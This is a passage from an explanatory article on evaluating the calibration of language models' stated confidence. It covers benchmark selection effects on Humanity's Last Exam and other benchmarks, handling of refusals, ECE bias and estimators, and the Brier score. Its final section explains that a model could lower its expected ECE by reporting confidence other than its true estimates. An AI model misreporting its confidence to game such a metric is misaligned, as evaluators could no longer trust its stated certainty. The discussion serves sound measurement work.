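where S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Most tests of calibration compare a confidence figure with a single right or wrong answer, but this one compares it with a known probability, so luck in the outcomes plays no part.

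The models underestimated how much the radius affected the probability of being right. With the 1-year radius, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year radius, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their guesses were good, with 10 of the 11 models coming within four percentage points of the 56.8% average accuracy of the best possible guesses.

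The researchers also calculated how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1, with a mean confidence of about 80%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17.

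Some of those models may have memorized the actuarial tables. An AI judge found clear use of specific table values in 22% of all responses, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only the responses that showed no sign of using table values. But that left only 35 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 from GPT-o3, so the check is mainly useful for the other models.

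### Why hard questions go with overconfidence

Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. They knew of it in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. Michael and colleagues, who trace it to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, favor regression to the mean as the explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. For the same reason, the children of very tall parents tend to be tall but shorter than their parents.

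A model can be calibrated over a full set of questions but miscalibrated on the hard and easy ones taken separately. Suppose half of all questions are hard, with a 60% success rate, and half are easy, with a 90% success rate. Model A recognizes the difficulty of half the questions in each group and gives the correct success rate as its confidence. It can't tell how difficult the others are, so it gives them 75%. Model A is perfectly calibrated at all three confidence levels, but its mean confidence is 67.5% on the hard questions and 82.5% on the easy ones. It is therefore overconfident by 7.5 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 7.5 points on the easy ones.

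Model B's confidence is always 60% or 90%, but one time in four it treats a hard question as easy or an easy one as hard. Its mean confidence matches Model A's on both hard and easy questions. But Model B is miscalibrated, because its 90% answers are right only 82.5% of the time and its 60% answers 67.5% of the time.

A hard-easy effect does not prove miscalibration, because it can appear in a calibrated model whenever the model can't fully detect how difficult a question is. LifeEval is stronger evidence of miscalibration than most such results because the question states the radius, so the models could have lowered their confidence accordingly.

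Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that random error alone can make the same set of people's judgments look too extreme when grouped by stated confidence and too timid when grouped by the true chance of success. Model B's errors show both patterns.

Other psychologists attributed overconfidence to how the questions were chosen. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked students which of two cities had more inhabitants, using pairs from a random sample of large West German cities. Students' confidence was within about one percentage point of their accuracy, but they were overconfident by about 14 points on the usual hand-picked general-knowledge questions. The paper proposed that people rely on cues that are right most of the time, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and that researchers looking for interesting questions tend to pick those where the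 cue misleads. Juslin (1994) found overconfidence on quiz questions that people had selected, but hardly any on randomly drawn ones.

But the hand-picked questions were also harder, so the overconfidence might be the hard-easy effect again. Griffin and Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random and asked, among other things, which had the higher rate of high-school graduation. On that question, people did about as well as chance but were clearly overconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) responded with a review of earlier studies. Average overconfidence was close to zero in studies with representative questions, and the hard-easy effect shrank greatly after they corrected for statistical artifacts. The dispute is about how much overconfidence remains when questions are chosen at random, and there is much less doubt that hand-picking questions can create it.

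### Keeping only the questions a model failed

Builders of AI benchmarks often select questions far more aggressively than the psychologists did. They test each question on existing models and discard the ones the models answer correctly.

Suppose a model always answers correctly on 80% of questions and has a 50% chance of doing so on each of the rest. It reports 90% confidence every time. It is calibrated, because its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A benchmark builder tries it on 1,000 of these questions and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. This removes the 800 it always answers correctly and about half of the other 200, leaving about 100. On a fresh attempt, the model gets about 50 of these right while still reporting 90% confidence, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points and any reasonable test would reject calibration.

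(A builder who reused the failed attempts instead of collecting fresh answers would find an accuracy of zero and a gap of 90 points. One who kept only the successes would find a fresh accuracy of about 94% and call the model underconfident.)

The 40-point gap appears in the filtered set but not in the original 1,000 questions. It matters to anyone whose questions resemble the filtered set, such as a user who brings the model only questions it has already failed. A user whose questions resemble the original 1,000 can rely on the 90%.

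However, the gap also shows that the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it always gets right from those it gets right half the time. A model that made this distinction would give 100% confidence on the former and 50% on the latter. After the same filtering, its confidence and success rate would both be 50%, so it would pass. More generally, if a model's confidence equals its success rate on every question, no filter based on separate attempts can make it look miscalibrated. A filtered benchmark therefore tests calibration on individual questions, which is a much stricter requirement than ordinary calibration.

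Perfect calibration on questions selected for failure is probably too demanding a standard for any real model. If a model has learned a false fact and repeats it on every attempt, its success rate is zero, and it would have to state 0% confidence in an answer it has no reason to doubt. Anyone who makes mistakes without knowing it will normally be somewhat overconfident on such questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more informative when the evaluator can compare it with the gap on unfiltered questions, or with other models' gaps on the same filtered set.

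### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the screening in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Before an author could submit a question, the system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

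They then asked eight models to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They measured root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root. RMS error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points, while o1 answered 8.0% correctly and had an error of 83 points.

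Those two models were used in the screening, so their results closely resemble the worked example. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, and they attribute the remaining accuracy to randomness in the models' answers. But screening does not fully explain the poor results, because Grok 2, which was not used in the screening, did about as badly, with 3.0% accuracy and an error of 87. The questions that some models of that period got wrong were evidently hard for others too.

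Phan and colleagues call the high calibration errors "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, and one that always answered correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible error. Kalai and colleagues are right about the measure, but the models in question resemble neither case, because they gave wrong answers with high confidence.

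Scores have risen a great deal since. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late November 2026, the leading entry had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Both answered the same questions, so the screening alone can't account for that difference. This is good evidence that the first is much better at lowering its confidence when such questions are beyond it. An entry with 20.3% accuracy had an error of 34, lower than the leader's.

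These figures don't show how the models behave on ordinary questions. Scale AI used the same procedure on GSM8k, a set of simple math word problems that models have nearly mastered. OpenAI's o3 got 96.7% of them right with a mean confidence of 84%, so it was underconfident by about 13 points. An evaluator who had only the GSM8k result would want to make o3 more confident, which would be a mistake if the model were about to face harder questions.

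### Faulty answer keys

Screening also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models fail 20% of the 970 sound ones. About 194 sound questions remain after screening, along with nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, since a model that answers those correctly appears to fail. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 13%.

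HLE seems to have had this problem. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organizers later audited samples of the questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

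They then retested several models on the questions whose wording or official answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. On the full text-only set, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. Mean confidence on the full set hardly changed for any model, so the improvement came almost entirely from marking more answers correct, and a good part of the apparent overconfidence was the grader's error.

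The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. Questions on which models disagreed with the answer key were more likely to be rechecked, and a reviewer who sees a model's answer may lean toward it. Both biases would raise measured accuracy and lower measured overconfidence.

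The benchmark has also changed. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 edition of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Calibration errors on that edition and on the original set therefore describe different populations of questions, and a difference between them could come from the questions rather than the models.

### Questions that nobody should be able to answer

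One way to avoid screening is to write questions whose difficulty has a known cause. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions describe objects being moved. Mathematics questions need several precise steps. Word-lookup questions ask for things like the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Unknowable questions ask about things a model could not have learned, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

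The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, which should have produced the most overconfidence if hard questions always produced it. The models gave their confidence as 25%, the chance of a correct random guess among four options, but were right considerably more often. Presumably the options were not equally plausible, and a model with a general idea of what kiosks look like can beat chance. The prompt also defined 25 as a random guess, so the models may have been following instructions as much as assessing themselves. Still, the result fits the statistical explanation of the hard-easy effect, since a model that can detect that a question is hard can lower its confidence.

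ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the unknowable questions the dominant cause of miscalibration in their results. This can't hold for every model. Most of the miscalibration of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had by far the worst score, came from severe overconfidence on the spatial and word-lookup questions, and it was slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones.

The equal split between categories is a design choice and doesn't match any user's real questions. If a model were underconfident by 20 points on unknowable questions and calibrated on everything else, its signed gap on this benchmark would be −5 points. For a user who asks an unknowable question one time in a hundred, the gap would be −0.2 points. The category results are more useful than the total because a reader can weight them by how often she asks each kind of question.

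### Refusals and dropped questions

Even a well-chosen set of questions can change after the model has responded, because some replies contain no usable answer. A model may refuse, run out of space or ignore the required format. How the evaluator handles these replies can affect the verdict as much as any screening of the questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse mostly on hard questions. The instructions for grading HLE tell the AI judge to enter 100% if a reply states no confidence, so a refusal would presumably count as a fully confident mistake. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at 80% confidence, gets 64 right and refuses the other 20.

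| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Random answer at 25% confidence | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Wrong answer at 100% confidence | 84% | 64% | +20 |

The RMS error under the last rule would be about 45 points, for a model that never gave a miscalibrated answer.

None of these treatments suits every refusal. Most refusals in ConfidenceBench were on word-lookup questions, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that declines for that reason may know the word, and 25% doesn't represent its confidence any better than 100% does. The published results also leave some doubt about how the rule worked. They list 488 of 600 responses for GPT-5 Nano, the number it did not refuse, but the stated method would have kept all 600.

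Refusals affect the results of recent models too. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 93.18% when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, also with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Scores that include a fallback model may fairly represent the service a customer gets, but a calibration error computed from such a run would mix the confidence of two models.

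Michael and colleagues dropped every reply they couldn't parse, along with 54 that contained hedges such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in usable form, so one model's formatting error removed a question for all of them. This reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The rule is reasonable for comparing models, because it gives them all the same questions, but it weakens the conclusions about each model. If long, difficult puzzles led to more unusable replies, the remaining 86 are easier than the original 230. Dropping hedged replies is also unfortunate in a study of confidence, because those replies expressed doubt.

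Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39 of the 86 puzzles left after such a cut, or 45%. Had it failed all 144 missing puzzles, its accuracy on the full set would have been 17%, and had it solved them all, 80%. Its mean confidence on the 86 was 71%, so without the missing replies we can't tell whether it was overconfident on the full set. The true accuracy is unlikely to be near either extreme, but reporting the range shows readers how much the result depends on assuming that the missing questions resemble the rest.

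### Defining the population and sampling from it

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by making her decisions in the right order.

1. She writes down the population before choosing any questions: who will ask them, on what subjects, in what language, over what period, and whether the model may search the web. "Questions that staff at this hospital put to the assistant in October" is a population. "Hard questions" is not, unless she says hard for whom.

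2. She draws questions at random from a record of that population, such as a log of real queries. Many real queries have no answer that anyone could mark right or wrong. She reports what share she had to leave out for this reason, because the gradable questions are themselves a selected group.

3. If hard questions are rare but important, she samples more of them and gives each group its true weight in the total. She defines difficulty without looking at the answers she is about to grade. LifeEval uses the radius, and *GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark on which people and models compete, uses the share of human players who had answered correctly by a given clue. If only the tested model's own success rate will do, she estimates it from separate attempts.

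4. She has experts check the answer key without seeing the models' answers. Where that is impractical, they check a random sample of all the questions. Checking only those the model got wrong would correct the key only in the model's favor.

5. She fixes the rule for refusals and unusable replies in advance, publishes their number for each model, and shows whether another reasonable rule would change the verdict.

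6. She reports mean confidence, accuracy and the number of questions for each difficulty group as well as for the whole.

Suppose 90% of the questions a company's assistant receives are routine and 10% are hard, and an evaluator grades 500 of each.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 92% | 95% | −3 |
| Hard | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| All 1,000 graded, counted equally | 86% | 77.5% | +8.5 |
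| Weighted 90 to 10, as in use | 90.8% | 91.5% | −0.7 |

The unweighted total would wrongly suggest that the assistant is overconfident in ordinary use. The weighted total is correct for the population, but it would mislead an employee who consults the assistant only for hard questions, so she needs the second row instead.

Where possible, the groups should be ones that a user can recognize before seeing the answer, such as subject or type of task. Model A was perfectly calibrated, but it still had a gap of 7.5 points in each group when the questions were split by a difficulty it could not fully detect. A similar gap in groups that anyone can tell apart is a more serious finding, because the model had the information it needed to adjust its confidence, and because a user can correct for the gap.

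## Measuring the size of the miscalibration

After grading, the evaluator has a confidence figure and a mark of 0 or 1 for each answer. Most people summarize these pairs with a binned estimate of ECE. This estimate depends on the number of answers and how they are binned, as well as on the model.

### Computing a binned ECE

She sorts the answers into bins by confidence. For each bin she takes the distance between mean confidence and the fraction correct, then weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

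ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b/n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, and conf_b and acc_b are that bin's mean confidence and accuracy. Suppose she has 200 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 12 | 60% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 14 | 70% | −5 | 0.5 |
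| 70–80% | 40 | 76% | 30 | 75% | +1 | 0.2 |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 36 | 90% | −5 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 80 | 96% | 68 | 85% | +11 | 4.4 |

The last column adds up to 6.6 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.066. A typical answer falls in a bin whose confidence and accuracy differ by about that much.

The ECE has no sign, so readers can't tell from it alone whether to trust the model more or less than its confidence suggests. This model is underconfident in three bins and overconfident in two, and its signed gap is only +2.6 points.

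The average also doesn't show how large the gap is in the worst bin. Two thirds of the error comes from answers above 90% confidence, where the gap is 11 points and users are most likely to act without checking. Some researchers therefore report the largest gap in any bin, the maximum calibration error (MCE). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the error in each bin for models that filled gaps in proofs and rated their own confidence. At the highest rating, the error was 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An error of 0.25 at that rating would mean that a model claiming to be about 95% sure was right only about 70% of the time. However, small bins can easily distort the MCE. With five answers at 80% confidence, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by 18 points.

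The average also hides differences between kinds of answer. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) measured the probability that six open-weight models gave to male and female pronouns in sentences about people with various jobs. It counted a choice as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators judged stereotypical. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.106 overall, but 0.052 when it chose the male pronoun and 0.162 when it chose the female one.

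They also split the sentences by the annotators' answer. On another dataset, this split gave Gemma-2-9B an error of 0.067 for male pronouns and 0.895 for female pronouns. These errors are much harder to interpret. A model that always chose the male pronoun with 52% confidence, and was right 52% of the time, would be calibrated, but its error would be 0.48 on the sentences where "male" was correct and 0.52 on the others.

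### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

ECE adds up the distances between accuracy and confidence across bins. Chance moves the accuracy in each bin a little above or below the confidence, and both count as error because distances are never negative.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Take a calibrated model and a bin of n_b answers, all with confidence close to p. The fraction correct has an average of p and a standard deviation (its typical chance fluctuation) of

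σ = √(p(1 − p)/n_b)

Unless the bin is very small, the fluctuations roughly follow a normal distribution, for which the average distance from the center is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. So the expected gap in the bin is √(2p(1 − p)/(π n_b)), and its expected contribution to the ECE is

(n_b/n) × √(2p(1 − p)/(π n_b))

With B bins of equal size, n_b is n/B, and the contributions add up to

expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ √(2B/(πn)) × average of √(p(1 − p))

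A typical value of √(p(1 − p)) is 0.4, which corresponds to 80% confidence. With ten bins, the expected ECE is then about 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.01 for 10,000. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives a comparable result for squared gaps. If a calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected squared error with K bins is almost exactly K/(6n). For ten bins and 200 answers, its square root is about 0.09. The expected ECE of 0.07 is about four fifths of that, because an average distance is about 0.8 of a root-mean-square distance.

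This finite-sample bias halves when the number of answers quadruples, and doubles when the number of bins quadruples. The bias also depends on the model's confidence. With 200 answers in ten equal bins, a calibrated model that is always about 97% sure has an expected ECE of 0.03, while one that is always 50% sure has an expected ECE of 0.09. Ranking the two by ECE would usually favor the first, even though both are calibrated.

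For the 200 answers in the table, a calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 4.4 points, and the observed ECE is 6.6. The 2.2-point difference should not be taken as the true error. The top bin's gap of 11 points is about five times its typical chance fluctuation, so it is almost certainly real. The gaps in the other four bins are all smaller than their typical fluctuations and could be entirely noise.

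Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They gave an imaginary model the confidence distribution of a real image classifier and made it perfectly calibrated. Then they drew 200 answers, computed the error with 15 bins, and repeated this a million times. The results were systematically well above zero. In other simulations, a calibrated model's estimate could still be 2 points too high with 5,000 answers. At 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or of 8%, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed. (They used a root-mean-square version of ECE, so their figures run somewhat higher than the formula's.)

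Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a bin's true gap is large, chance makes the measured gap bigger about as often as smaller, so the errors mostly average out. When the true gap is near zero, chance mostly makes the measured gap bigger, because it can't fall below zero. A developer who improves a model's calibration will therefore see the measured error fall by less than the true error.

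Small samples inflate ECE less when a model is badly miscalibrated, as a subsampling experiment by Sabir and colleagues shows. They took DeepSeek-8B's results on the 771 sentences of WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes, and drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences, 0.252 with 100 and 0.240 with 500. A calibrated model's expected ECE would have fallen much further between 50 and 500 sentences, from about 0.14 to 0.05 with ten bins. For this model, the variation between small samples was a bigger problem than the inflation. The standard deviation of the ECE was 0.038 with 50 sentences and 0.008 with 500. The second figure understates the variation to expect with new sentences, because random subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

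### How wide bins hide errors

Binning can also underestimate the error. Suppose a model assigns 82% confidence to some questions and gets 95% of them right, and assigns 88% confidence to equally many others and gets 75% right. Both confidence levels are off by 13 points. But in a single bin from 80% to 90%, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE.

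*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data a binned error is never larger than the true error, but can be far smaller. For any choice of bins and any model whose confidence varies continuously, the paper constructs a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

That construction is artificial, but they found a smaller version of the effect in a real image classifier. They first recalibrated it by using separate graded images to adjust its confidence. On 25,000 other ImageNet images, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. Anyone repeating this check needs to correct for chance, because extra bins also increase the finite-sample bias. If a calibrated model gives 25,000 answers with confidence near 80%, the bias in its root-mean-square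 error is about 0.01 with 15 bins and 0.025 with 100.

So the number of bins is a compromise. For B bins and n answers, *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an upper bound on the sampling bias proportional to √(B/n) and, provided the calibration curve has no sudden jumps, one on the binning bias proportional to 1/B. Balancing the two bounds makes the best number of bins proportional to the cube root of n, so fifty times as many answers justify fewer than four times as many bins. The constants depend on the unknown calibration curve, so this rule can't give the best number of bins for a particular n.

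If a model gives confidence figures like 0.8137, the evaluator may see each figure only once, and one graded answer gives almost no information about how often the model is right at that figure. She has to assume that the model is right about as often at nearby figures, such as 0.8140. Chatterjee and Barber prove that, without some such assumption, no estimator of the squared calibration error is accurate for every population, however many answers it uses.

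Binning is often easier when language models are asked for a percentage. If a model only gives 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, the evaluator can put each figure in its own bin, so errors at different confidence levels can't cancel within a bin. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide whether 90% belongs with the eighties or the nineties, a choice that can noticeably change the ECE of a model that outputs 90% very often.

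### Better estimates and other measures

The simplest improvement is to still estimate the binned error, but with bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins reduced bias for each binned estimator they tried, on data modeled on ten image classifiers. Those classifiers gave most of their answers very high confidence, so equal-width bins put many answers in the top bin and only a few in each of the others.

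A debiased estimate subtracts the expected effect of chance. Meteorologists devised it for squared gaps:

debiased squared error = sum of (n_b/n) × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. In the table of 200 answers, the uncorrected squared error is 0.0059, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 7.7 points. The corrected squared error is 0.0014, or 3.8 points. That is probably too low, since the top bin alone implies about 6.5 points. The other bins happened to lie closer to the diagonal than they usually would by chance, so most of their contributions are negative. The correction removes most of the bias on average, but the estimate from a single sample can still be misleading, and it can be negative for a well-calibrated model.

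Kumar and colleagues show that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. With it, the number of answers required for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins. The correction does not account for errors that cancel inside a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. The sweep was less biased than the debiased estimate for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimate can also affect which recalibration method is selected. When they compared three methods on each of ten classifiers, the best method according to the standard ECE matched their reference answer for three classifiers,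 and the best according to the sweep matched it for seven.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for language models. The sweep assumes that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption with an argument about how classifiers are trained, which does not obviously extend to percentages that a chatbot writes as text. In the table above, accuracy falls from 90% to 85% in the top bin. The sweep treats such a drop as noise and stops adding bins. If the drop is real, the sweep may merge the answers that should stay separate.

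*V-ECE* (2026) notes that, for absolute gaps, an evaluator only needs to know where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. She can then average confidence minus mark over the overconfident answers and mark minus confidence over the underconfident ones. A mistake about the direction matters in proportion to the gap at that point, so mistakes matter little where the model is nearly calibrated. She should learn the directions from a separate set of answers, because otherwise she will fit them to the noise.

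Smooth ECE replaces bins and their abrupt boundaries with a weighted average, in which each answer counts most at its own confidence level and less at levels further away. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses it for language models with a smoothing width of 0.05, which makes it similar to ordinary ECE with bins five points wide. The width can also be set automatically, but the paper uses a fixed one because it is easier to interpret and to compare with earlier work.

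Distance from calibration is an alternative to the true ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines it as the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model. This measure is useful because the true ECE can jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence changes to 50.1% where it is right and 49.9% where it is wrong, its true ECE rises to 0.499, because every 50.1% answer is right and every 49.9% answer is wrong. Its distance from calibration is at most 0.001, since moving each figure by a tenth of a point restores the original model. A user who reads whole percentages would see 50% in both cases, so the smaller number is surely the sensible one for them.

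*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known and probably none exists. It also proves that the number of answers needed to estimate the distance grows with the number of possible questions. Researchers therefore use approximations, including versions of the distance that use only confidence figures and marks. Smooth ECE is another approximation, but it is loose at a fixed width. By the bounds in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a smooth ECE of 0.10 at width 0.05 is compatible with any distance from about 0.005 to 0.15.

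The rank-based measure of Chatterjee and Barber, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a width. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each confidence from its mark, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and adds up:

rankECE = (1/n) × sum of (Y_i − P_i)(Y_(i+1) − P_(i+1))

If the model is calibrated, neighboring differences are unrelated, so their products average zero. If its confidence is 90% but it is right 70% of the time, each difference averages −0.2 and the products average 0.04, which is the squared error. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is only slightly lower unless the calibration curve rises and falls many times.

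In tests on Amazon reviews with four sentiment classifiers, rankECE came closer to the squared ECE than binned estimates did. Chatterjee and Barber took their reference value for the squared ECE from a debiased binned estimate on 50,000 reviews, so that value is itself approximate. The finer resolution of rankECE also makes it noisier in small samples. For a calibrated model with 200 answers near 80% confidence, rankECE typically fluctuates by about 0.011, which is equivalent to an 11-point error before squaring. A debiased estimate with ten bins fluctuates by about 0.004.

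| Measure | What it estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with equal-count bins | Average gap between bin confidence and bin accuracy | Above zero for calibrated models, and errors cancel within bins |
| Debiased estimate | Squared binned error | Can be negative, and errors cancel within bins |
| Sweep | Binned error, with the number of bins set by the data | Assumes accuracy never falls as confidence rises |
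| Smooth ECE | Average gap after smoothing | Depends on the smoothing width |
| Distance from calibration | Smallest average change that would make the model calibrated | Hard to compute exactly |
| rankECE | Squared ECE without bins | Noisy in small samples |

With a few hundred answers, a debiased estimate from five to ten equal-count bins is probably the best of these. If the model states only a few distinct confidence values, each value can have its own bin. With tens of thousands of answers, rankECE is attractive because the evaluator doesn't have to justify a choice of bins. The evaluator should choose an estimator in advance, since trying several and reporting the smallest result would add a downward bias.

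### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score, a mean squared difference, needs no bins either, and its standard decomposition shows what it measures besides calibration. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes it out, crediting Murphy (1973). With the answers grouped by confidence,

Brier score = sum of (n_k/n)(conf_k − acc_k)² − sum of (n_k/n)(acc_k − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

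where acc is the accuracy on all the answers. The equation is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence. The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the model's confidence separates questions it usually gets right from those it often gets wrong. The last term, called uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

A model can therefore make up for worse calibration with better resolution. The first two models in the table are the calibrated ones compared earlier. One always gives 80% confidence, and the other gives 95% on half its questions and 65% on the other half. The third model is also 80% accurate and splits its questions evenly.

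| Stated confidence and actual accuracy | Calibration part | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all, right on 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 95% and 65%, right on 95% and 65% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 90% and 70%, right on 98% and 62% | 0.0064 | 0.0324 | 0.134 |

The only miscalibrated model, with an ECE of 8 points, has the best Brier score. The score is justified in a sense, because the model's confidence best separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and a user could correct its confidence levels. But someone who treats its 70% confidence as a 70% chance of being right will be wrong more often than she expects.

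*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows by simulation that two forecasters can have the same Brier score but differ in calibration. Hoessly drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and compared a forecaster that was always 0.1 too high with one that was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for perfect forecasts. The first overstated the probability by 0.095 on average, while the second had no average bias and was almost perfectly calibrated, because its errors in the two directions balanced at most confidence levels.

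The Brier score also depends heavily on the questions. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that matched the true probabilities of smoking scored 0.168, while predictions of osteoporosis that were all 0.1 too high got a better (lower) score of 0.064. Osteoporosis was rare in his data, so even crude predictions of it score low. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions is therefore close to meaningless.

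Published tables can also mislead by being internally inconsistent. Sabir and colleagues report that, on one dataset, Falcon3-7B had the best Brier score of their six models (0.356, against 0.432 for GPT-J-6B) but twice GPT-J's ECE. This comparison shows little, because the columns can't all follow the stated definitions. GPT-J's Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, is higher than its reported mean absolute difference of 0.374. That is impossible when no difference is larger than 1.

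### When misreporting lowers the measured error

The Brier score does have one property that ECE lacks. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q. A measure is truthful if, as here, a model that knows the true probabilities gets its lowest expected error by reporting them. The Brier score is not a measure of calibration, though, because even a calibrated model's score doesn't shrink toward zero as the answers accumulate.

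ECE does shrink, but it isn't truthful, because a model can lower its expected ECE by reporting something other than its real estimates. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 70% chance on each of 50 others. If it reports these figures, they fall into separate bins, and the formula for a calibrated model gives an expected ECE of about 4.3 points. If it reports 80% every time, all 100 answers share one bin, chance has less effect, and the expected ECE is 3.1 points. Reporting 81% every time is miscalibrated but still gives only 3.2 points.

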